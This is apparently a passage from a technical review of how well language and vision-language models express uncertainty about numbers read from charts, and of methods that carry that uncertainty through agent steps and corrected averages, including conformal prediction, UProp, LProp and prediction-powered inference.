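The best evidence here comes from planted errors. Yang and colleagues had a large model write correct responses, then made exactly one part wrong, for example by changing a number in the description. They made about 18,000 pairs of correct and altered responses for each part. The error lowered confidence by an average of only 0.053 in the smaller trained model and 0.065 in the larger one, compared with 0.059 and 0.084 before training. Models reacted least to errors in the description. If a model is 80% confident in a correct description of a chart and someone changes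 a 52 to an 82, it will typically still be about 75% confident or more.

Some of these errors were hard to spot. A separate model, shown the image and both descriptions, identified the wrong one in 75.5% of sampled pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Even so, a five-point change in the score can't reliably distinguish a misread chart from a correctly read one.

The reply therefore casts doubt on whether the visual score detects individual misreadings, but it doesn't refute VL-Calibration's lower ECE, whose figures it copies from the original paper. The ECE improvement was unreliable on two broader benchmarks outside mathematics. After the training, the smaller model's ECE rose from 0.317 to 0.352 on one and from 0.200 to 0.223 on the other, though the larger model's fell on both. Such confidence scores may help estimate how many charts in a batch the model got wrong, provided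 the batch resembles the training problems, but they are much weaker evidence about which ones.

### Ranges for estimates and forecasts

A confidence score rates one answer, whereas a range shows how far off the answer might be. The most direct tests of ranges use questions without images. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval in *LLMs are Overconfident*. It consists of rough estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and its test set has 500 questions. They asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges at several confidence levels. Ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time on average.

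Asking for more certainty hardly changed the ranges' coverage. The results for GPT-4o mini show this, and also what happened when the researchers built the ranges from the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer:

| Requested coverage | Coverage of written ranges | Coverage of ranges from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

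The model's probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its written ranges did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only part of the range of plausible answers each time and leaves out the extremes. That would explain why coverage stays flat, but it remains a hypothesis.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested 11 larger and newer models on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search older news articles and had to give 90% ranges. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, and the lowest was 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the models of late 2026 may be closer to 90%.

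Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when the answer was over 100,000. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.4's coverage was only 68.2% when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level. Models gave wider ranges when their estimates were worse, but the ranges were still too narrow.

The benchmark computes the Winkler score on logarithms so that questions with large numbers don't dominate the average. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4 on this measure, despite slightly lower coverage, because it gave narrower ranges around plausible values.

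Models might give better ranges for chart readings than for forecasts, because a bar in a chart has a definite height, while forecasts are uncertain partly because the future is uncertain. They might also give worse ranges, since most of them were more overconfident about pictures than about text.

### Correcting ranges with known answers

Overconfident ranges can still be useful if someone measures how much too narrow they are. Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction, which widens a model's ranges according to its results on questions with known answers. For 90% ranges on growth rates from charts, it would work like this:

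1. Collect 99 charts with known growth rates, and ask the model for a range on each.
2. For each chart, record how far the true growth lies outside the range. If it is inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
3. Sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n charts and a target of 1 − α, it is number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Widen every new range by this amount at both ends.

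If the 90th number is 4 points, a stated range of 7% to 10% becomes 3% to 14%. If it is negative, the stated ranges were too wide, so the correction narrows them. On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the requested level and cut the Winkler score for 99% ranges by more than half.

The method suits calculations from images because it compares the final result with the true value. It therefore accounts for reading errors, wrong formulas and arithmetic slips together, without requiring anyone to know how they are correlated or why the original ranges were too narrow.

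The guarantee assumes that new charts are exchangeable with those used for the correction, meaning roughly that both come from the same mixture. If a developer uses clean digital charts for the correction and customers then send photographs, the guarantee no longer applies. Changing the model or prompt also requires a new set of measurements.

The guarantee also covers only the average across all charts. If half the charts have printed values and half don't, 90% coverage overall could mean 99% on the first half and 81% on the second. A developer can reduce this problem by making a separate correction for each kind of chart, but that takes more charts with known answers. For 99% ranges, the formula requires at least 99 of each kind.

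Even rare large misreadings can make every range much wider. If 2% of readings contain a wrong leading digit that puts the growth rate off by 60 percentage points, valid 99% ranges must extend about 60 points further in both directions for every chart. Widening every range by the same amount also suits some results better than others, since four points is half of an 8% growth rate but only about 3% of a 133% growth rate.

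### Ranges for quantities in images

No published test seems to have required models to give a range for a quantity calculated from values read from an image, such as the growth between two bars. The closest tests cover only the reading step.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision to count objects in photographs and give 95% ranges, and found poor calibration. A year later, Borszukovszki and colleagues used 13 of these photographs with added noise, blur and compression. In most cases, the models' 95% ranges contained the correct count for at most three of the 13 photographs (less than 25%). The models' guesses were often close, but their ranges were too narrow. The test is small and the models are old. The photographs were also chosen to be nearly impossible to count exactly, and the reference answer for one, of a flock of birds,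 was itself a range of 250 to 280.

Other studies produce ranges from images without asking the model to state them. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) fits a statistical model to a vision-language model's internal representations of artworks and uses it to give an 80% range for each artwork's date. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses conformal prediction to put 90% ranges around the quality scores that models give to captions and to answers about images. Chartography and MaterialFigBENCH use their ranges to grade the models' answers.

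A proper test would be fairly easy to build, because a program can draw thousands of charts with known values. The test could ask a model for a 95% range on each of two bars and another on the growth rate between them. This would show how often the ranges contain the true values and whether they are consistent with each other. If a model gives 46 to 50 for the first bar and 50 to 54 for the second, and the errors are independent, the 95% range for growth is about 2% to 14%. A stated range of 7% to 10% would be far too narrow unless the two bars shared nearly all of their error, as they would if the model misplaced the axis.

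### Why a probability is not an error bar

"80% confident that growth was 8.3%" sounds precise, but its meaning depends on what counts as correct. With the sales chart's standard uncertainty of 3.1 points and normally distributed errors, the same estimate could carry very different confidences:

| What counts as correct | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|
| Within 5% of the true value, or about 0.4 points | 11% |
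| Within 3 points | 67% |
| Within 6 points | 95% |

A model trained on benchmarks with a 5% tolerance might learn to state 11% confidence in an estimate that a user who only needs a rough figure would consider reliable.

A model's stated confidence in a value doesn't show how large the error is if the value is wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a bar is 52. If it estimated the value from the bar's height and is wrong, it is probably off by about one unit, but if it misread a printed digit, it may be off by 30. The confidence is the same in both cases, so it can't replace the standard uncertainty in the propagation formula.

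A stated confidence is more useful when it specifies how close the answer should be to the truth. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked 11 text models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Together, these probabilities describe an error distribution, much as a set of ranges would. The models were badly overconfident about being within 1 year, giving an average probability of 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%.

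The reasoning models in that study were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 over all four distances, compared with 0.150 for the ordinary chat models. However, official life tables cover this question and models may have learned them in training, whereas no such table exists for a newly drawn chart.

### An honest report

Neither a confidence nor a range is enough for someone who has to rely on the result or pass it to another program. For the sales chart, an honest report would contain something like this, with invented figures for the test charts and the chance of a larger mistake:

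| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Growth of about 8%, with a 95% range from 2% to 14% |
| Values read | 48 and 52, judged against the axis because the bars have no printed values |
| Uncertainty of each value | 1 unit, measured on 200 similar charts with known values |
| Shared errors | Assumed to be none, though a misread axis would affect both bars |
| Calculation | 52/48 − 1, the second year compared with the first |
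| Chance of a larger mistake | About 3% for a wrong bar or label, not included in the range |
| Answer to the question | An 86% chance that growth exceeded 5%, or about 84% allowing for larger mistakes |

The last figure is approximate. If a larger mistake makes the answer no better than a coin toss, the chance that the answer is right is 0.97 × 86% + 0.03 × 50%, or 85%. If a larger mistake always makes the answer wrong, the chance is 83%.

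A model can supply the values and the calculation, and a user can check both against the image. The uncertainty of each value should come from measured errors wherever possible, because models' own estimates of it have been too low in nearly every test. If the uncertainty does come from a model, the report should label it as the model's estimate so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement.

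## Methods that carry uncertainty through later steps

A report that gives growth as about 8%, with a range from 2% to 14%, helps a person, but the next program will often take only the 8. If that program averages the growth of many companies or compares it with a forecast, the range has to travel with the number. Three families of method try to achieve this, and they carry different things:

| Method | What it carries forward | What it needs | What it misses |
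|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that compute with distributions | The values that each input might have, with their probabilities | A sound error distribution for every reading | Any error that the distribution leaves out |
| Uncertainty estimates for language-model agents | A score or a list of possible answers | Repeated runs, access to the model's internals, or labelled examples | How far off a number could be |
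| Correction with a hand-checked sample | The average error and its uncertainty | True values for a random sample of images | The error in any single answer |

### Programs that compute with distributions

Most programs store a reading as a plain number. In 2014, Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, in *Uncertain〈T〉*, proposed a data type that holds a probability distribution instead. The T stands for an ordinary type, such as a number or a map position. They argued that plain numbers encourage three kinds of bug:

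- **Estimates as facts.** The program ignores the error in its inputs.
- **Compounded error.** A calculation combines several uncertain inputs, and the result can be much less accurate than any of them.
- **False yes-or-no answers.** A comparison turns an uncertain value into a definite "true" or "false".

Their main example is GPS. Phones report a position with an error radius. Of the 100 popular Windows Phone apps the researchers examined, 22 used GPS, and only one of those, Pizza Hut's, acted on the radius. The researchers then recorded a walk and calculated the speed every second. The average was a plausible 3.5 mph, but some speeds were 30, 33 and 59 mph. To get 59 mph, two consecutive positions must have been about 26 metres apart.

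Speed is sensitive to position errors because the program divides the distance by a single second. Phones at the time could at best place each position within 4 metres of the truth 95% of the time. At that accuracy, the two position errors combine to 4√2, or 5.7, metres, so the 95% margin for the speed is 5.7 metres per second, or 12.7 mph. The problem gets worse when a program compares the speed with a limit. If it issued speeding tickets above 60 mph, for example, a driver doing 57 mph would have a 32% chance of getting one.

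With the new type, a developer writes arithmetic in the usual way, but instead of calculating a result immediately, the program records each operation in a graph that links the result to its inputs. When it reaches a comparison such as "speed > 4", it uses the Monte Carlo method, which is built into the language, to estimate the probability that the comparison is true. It draws a random value for every input, calculates the result from the graph, and repeats the process. By default, the program treats the comparison as true if it is more likely true than false, but the developer can require a probability of, say, 90%.

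The program draws ten samples at a time and stops once a statistical test gives a clear result. If the probability is too close to the threshold, the test may accept neither "greater" nor "smaller", so the developer has to decide what should happen then. On the recorded walk, the ordinary program would have reported a running pace of over 7 mph for 30 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the new version. Adding the fact that people hardly ever walk at 10 mph removed the absurd speeds.

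A program could handle the sales chart in the same way. In this sketch, each bar has its own reading error with a standard deviation of 0.6 units, and both share an axis error of 0.8 units. Together, these give each bar a standard uncertainty of 1 unit:

```
axis   = Normal(0, 0.8)
first  = Normal(48, 0.6) + axis
second = Normal(52, 0.6) + axis
growth = second / first - 1

if probability(growth > 0.05) > 0.9:
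    answer "yes"
else if probability(growth < 0.05) > 0.9:
    answer "no"
else:
    answer "cannot tell"
```

Both bars share an axis variable, so the program uses the same axis error for both in each trial, and most of that error cancels when it calculates growth. The probability that growth exceeded 5% is about 97%, so the answer is "yes". If the developer leaves out the axis variable and gives each bar an independent error of 1 unit, the probability is 86.5% and the answer is "cannot tell".

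Uncertain〈T〉 treats separate inputs as independent unless an expert specifies otherwise. If the developer forgets to specify that the same axis error affects several bars, the sum of those bars will look too certain.

The data type also can't supply the 0.6 and the 0.8. Bornholt and colleagues expected experts to provide the distributions, and for GPS they derived one from a theoretical model. No comparable theory exists for a vision-language model's reading errors, so someone has to measure those errors on similar charts with known values. If the distribution is wrong, the uncertainty will be wrong at every later step, even if the program calculates correctly.

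The uncertainty can also disappear in the final output. The paper's example program prints only the average speed, which looks as precise as before. A list of possible datasets, such as the 50 that StochIKM produces for each survival curve, is harder to ignore, because the analyst has to decide what to do with all 50.

### Scores for a whole task

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, for example by searching for a document, reading it and deciding what to look up next. Most of its intermediate results are text, so they have no standard deviation. Methods for agents therefore usually give each step an uncertainty score and combine the scores. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, used a weighted root mean square over N steps:

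U = √( (1/N) Σ (Wᵢ Uᵢ)² )

Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. Wᵢ is a weight that should be higher if the agent has gone off track. To set Wᵢ, a small language model measures how far the agent's work has strayed from the question and how poorly the information the agent found matches what it was trying to do. A hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden state from a series of observations, then uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, moderately off or far off. It is trained on examples labelled with those three states.

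Zhao and colleagues compared SAUP with five established methods designed for single answers, using three sets of questions with Llama 3 and GPT-4o. They reported an improvement of up to 20% in the ranking score, which measures how well the uncertainty scores separate wrong answers from correct ones.

SAUP's formula resembles the propagation formula for measurements, but it divides by the number of steps, so four equally uncertain steps get the same score as one if their weights are equal. The weights also depend on the text of the steps, not on the calculation. A task that adds 48 and 52 could get the same weights as one that subtracts them, although the same reading errors are far larger relative to the difference than to the sum.

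Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, instead split the uncertainty of each step into two parts. Intrinsic uncertainty arises at the step itself, and extrinsic uncertainty comes from earlier steps. For a first step with outcome X and a second with outcome Y, the split is

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y)

The entropy H(Y) measures how unpredictable Y is. H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known, and the mutual information I(X; Y) is the entropy that knowing X removes.

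Suppose a model reads the second bar of the sales chart as 52 in 90% of attempts and as 82 in the other 10%, and code then calculates the growth. A given reading always produces the same growth, so the calculation has zero intrinsic uncertainty. The result inherits all of its 0.47 bits of entropy from the reading, so a method that measured only the calculation step would give an uncertainty of zero.

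For a real agent, the possible sequences of decisions multiply too quickly to examine them all. UProp estimates the two parts from a sample:

1. The model proposes ten possible decisions for the first step, and the program picks one at random.
2. The model continues from that decision and proposes ten for the next step, and so on until it reaches an answer.
3. The program repeats the whole process ten times.
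4. It estimates the intrinsic uncertainty from the probabilities of the proposals at each step, and the extrinsic uncertainty from how much the proposals at earlier steps differed.

A five-step task would need about 500 model outputs. Duan and colleagues compared UProp with seven single-step methods, whose scores they averaged over the steps. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp's mean ranking score over five models, all now old, was 0.771, against 0.748 for the best of the seven. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the scores were 0.628 and 0.593. Both gains are small, and 0.628 isn't far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

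Inherited uncertainty seems to matter. Removing it lowered the ranking scores on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points, while removing intrinsic uncertainty lowered them by 1.1 to 7.4 points. Duan and colleagues also found that inherited uncertainty dominated in later steps. This is partly because the method adds a contribution from every earlier step.

### Predicting failure and bounding an error

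Both teams built their scores to predict whether an agent's final answer is wrong. Like a stated confidence, such a score doesn't show how large an error might be. Suppose the model in the chart example reads the bar as 53, instead of 82, in 10% of attempts:

| Readings of the second bar | Inherited entropy | Inherited standard deviation of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 (90%) or 53 (10%) | 0.47 bits | 0.6 points |
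| 52 (90%) or 82 (10%) | 0.47 bits | 18.8 points |

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so replacing 82 with 53 doesn't change it. The last column uses variance, which depends on the values too. Duan and colleagues in fact describe the split in terms of variance before they switch to entropy:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

The first term on the right is the intrinsic part and the second is the inherited part. This version would be much more useful for numerical answers, because the square root of the variance is in the same units as the answer.

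UProp also handles numbers poorly because it measures the difference between decisions by comparing them as text. Suppose the correct reading is 52. When the numbers are compared on their own, 53 and 82 look equally close to 52 because each shares one digit with it. A reading of 49 looks further away than 82 because it shares neither digit, although it is off by only 3 units.

Good ranking scores can't rule out such problems, because they depend only on the order of the uncertainty scores, not their size. An answer just outside the tolerance also counts the same in these scores as one that is ten times too high.

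Switching to variance wouldn't solve everything, since it would still come from the model's own repeated readings, which can't reveal a systematic error.

### Passing on the alternatives

A confidence score also leaves out the alternative readings. Suppose one step reads the second bar as 82 with 60% confidence, and a later step finds a sentence that gives the total for the two years as 100. The later step can detect that 48 and 82 don't add up to 100. But if it received only "82, 60% confident", it doesn't have the first step's other candidate, 52.

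Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, published in November, pass on the possible answers themselves:

1. The first step produces a list of candidate answers with weights that add up to 1. For open questions, it takes the candidates from four attempts and adds an "other" category.
2. Each candidate keeps a vector from the model's internal state, which contains information about that answer that the weight alone would lose.
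3. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network uses the vectors and the evidence to adjust the weights.
4. The candidate with the highest weight becomes the answer, and its uncertainty is 1 minus that weight.

The main step of the update multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the chart example, the weights start at 0.6 for 82 and 0.4 for 52. If the network uses the printed total to raise the logarithm of the weight for 52 by 2, that weight becomes 0.4 × e², or about 2.96. Rescaling brings it to 0.83, so the agent has corrected its reading without looking at the chart again.

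Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other methods, including SAUP, UProp and AUQ. AUQ keeps written confidence statements and explanations in the agent's memory, and makes the model reconsider before it acts. These are the ranking scores with Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Questions | SAUP | UProp | AUQ | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.590 | 0.558 | 0.704 | 0.796 |
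| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.507 | 0.462 | 0.601 | 0.687 |
| MMLU mathematics (multiple choice) | 0.648 | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.810 |
| HotpotQA (open questions) | 0.648 | 0.653 | 0.593 | 0.747 |

LProp also did best with Mistral 7B on all four sets. It gave better answers too, although the size of the gain varied. On the mathematics questions, it scored 58.9 out of 100 with Mistral, compared with 46.8 for the best other method. With Qwen, the scores were much closer, at 89.5 and 89.2. On average, LProp processed 61% less text than AUQ and 71% less than UProp.

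The comparison probably favors LProp, because its networks learn from questions with known answers in each benchmark, while UProp needs no such training. The researchers split each question into a first step with private evidence and a second step that received only the handover and new public evidence. With Mistral, 9 of the other methods' 16 ranking scores were below 0.5, which is worse than chance, so the test may have suited those methods badly.

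Changing what LProp passes on is a better test of the main idea. When Shi and colleagues passed only the probabilities, or replaced the vectors with a short text summary, the second step corrected fewer wrong answers. The vectors therefore seem to contain something useful that the probabilities and summaries lack.

LProp needs access to the model's internal state, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. A developer who switches to another model may have to retrain the networks. None of the tests used images, and the fixed list of candidates could also be a problem for chart readings. If the true value is 52 and the list contains only 82 and 25, new evidence can move weight to "other" but can't produce 52.

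### Few tests with images

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 papers for *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and found little work on errors that begin with an image. If an agent misreads a screen, the wrong information enters its history before it starts to reason. A later step may then be well calibrated about its own reasoning and still be confidently wrong. They recommend separate estimates for whether the agent identified the right thing in the image and whether its decision is right given what it identified. VL-Calibration's two scores are one of the few examples of this approach. A benchmark that records only whether the whole task succeeded can't test the two estimates separately.

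The survey also found no shared collection of agent runs from different fields that researchers could use to compare these methods. Its literature search ended in July 2026, so it doesn't cover LProp.

Lin and colleagues tested stated confidence in experiments without images. After every step, agents gave the probability that they would complete their task, and the researchers compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. On simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, the baseline had a ranking score of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for the model's own forecasts. Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts scored 0.293, so its more confident runs were more likely to fail. But on HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked answers better than the step count did. A new method should therefore at least beat the step count on the task it will be used for.

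An average over a whole run can also hide forecast errors. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, although only 15 of the 300 runs lasted that long. On the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B typically made its first mistake about a third of the way through, with 86% stated confidence in that step. Only 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded.

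Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that SAUP and UProp rely on repeated sampling, word probabilities or labelled runs, which are usually unavailable or too expensive with commercial models. Matsnev's alternative uses only the prompt. At each step, the model rates its confidence in its action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request is. If the incompleteness rating is high enough, the agent asks the user a question.

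Matsnev tested this on household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. Averaged over five models, the agents' F1 score for asking questions at the right times was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. This F1 score penalises both missed and unnecessary questions. For a chart, the method could catch a request for "the growth" that doesn't specify the years. It wouldn't catch a misread bar, because the request would still be clear.

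### Correcting an average with a hand-checked sample

Sometimes the final result is an average over thousands of images, such as the mean growth rate in a large set of company charts. Checking every reading would be too much work, but checking a few hundred may be enough to correct the average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their examples included estimating the share of galaxies that are spiral from telescope images and deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images.

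Let f(x) be the model's answer for image x and y the true value. The model reads N images, and people find the true values for a separate random sample of n images, which the model also reads. The estimate of the mean is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The x′ⱼ are the unchecked images and the xᵢ the checked ones. The first term is the average of the machine readings, and the second corrects it by the average error in the checked sample. The variance of the estimate is

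Var(μ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Suppose a model reads 10,000 charts and the average growth is 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between charts. People check another 200 charts and find that the true growth is 0.8 points lower than the model's answer on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The corrected estimate is 5.2%, and its standard error is √(12²/10,000 + 3²/200), or 0.24 points. If the true values for the 200 charts average 4.6% and also have a standard deviation of 12 points, the three ways to estimate the mean compare as follows:

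| Estimate based on | Mean growth | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine readings only | 6.0% | 0.12 points | 5.8% to 6.2% |
| 200 checked charts only | 4.6% | 0.85 points | 2.9% to 6.3% |
| Both | 5.2% | 0.24 points | 4.7% to 5.7% |

The machine readings alone give the narrowest range, but that range does not account for their systematic error. An estimate from the checked charts alone is unbiased but imprecise. Without the machine readings, people would have to check about 2,400 charts to match the precision of the combined estimate.

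The method saves work only if the readings are good enough. If the errors in this example had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 3, the combined standard error would be 1.07 points, which is worse than ignoring the model. *PPI++*, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), avoids this by multiplying the machine readings in both terms by a weight λ. The best value is

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)]

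With errors of 15 points, λ is about 0.21 and the standard error is 0.83 points, slightly better than with the checked charts alone.

A developer can also check more of the charts that the model is likely to misread. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this that divides the data into groups and corrects each one separately. Suppose the model's errors are 0.5 points on the half of the charts that have printed values and 4.2 points on the half that don't. Checking 21 charts of the first kind and 179 of the second, instead of 100 of each, lowers the standard error from 0.24 to about 0.20 points.

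In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use the model's uncertainty about each item to set the probability that a person checks it. They then weight each checked item by 1 divided by that probability. This method suits imperfect confidence scores because poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of being checked.

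The guarantee depends on how people choose and check the sample:

- The checked images must be a random sample from the same collection as the others, or have known selection probabilities. If people skip blurred scans because they are hard to check, the correction will leave out some of the worst errors.
- The values that people record must be correct. If they make the same mistake as the model, the correction can't detect it.
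- The basic method requires a model that hasn't trained on the checked images, because its errors on them would be unusually small.
- The sample must be large enough to include rare large errors. If one chart in 200 has a misread digit that adds 60 points of growth, these errors raise the average by 0.3 points. But 37% of random samples of 200 charts would contain none of them, and the stated range would then be too narrow.

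Individual answers can still be wrong even after a perfect correction for the average error. Subtracting 0.8 points from the sales chart's 8.3% gives 7.5%, but the error on a single chart still has a standard deviation of 3 points. If such errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true growth runs from 1.6% to 13.4%. If the model had read this chart correctly, the subtraction would make the answer worse.

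Li's test with meal photographs also found a tiny average error but large errors on individual meals. For single answers, a developer could instead use the checked examples for conformal correction. This would give each answer a more realistic range but wouldn't make the answer itself more accurate.
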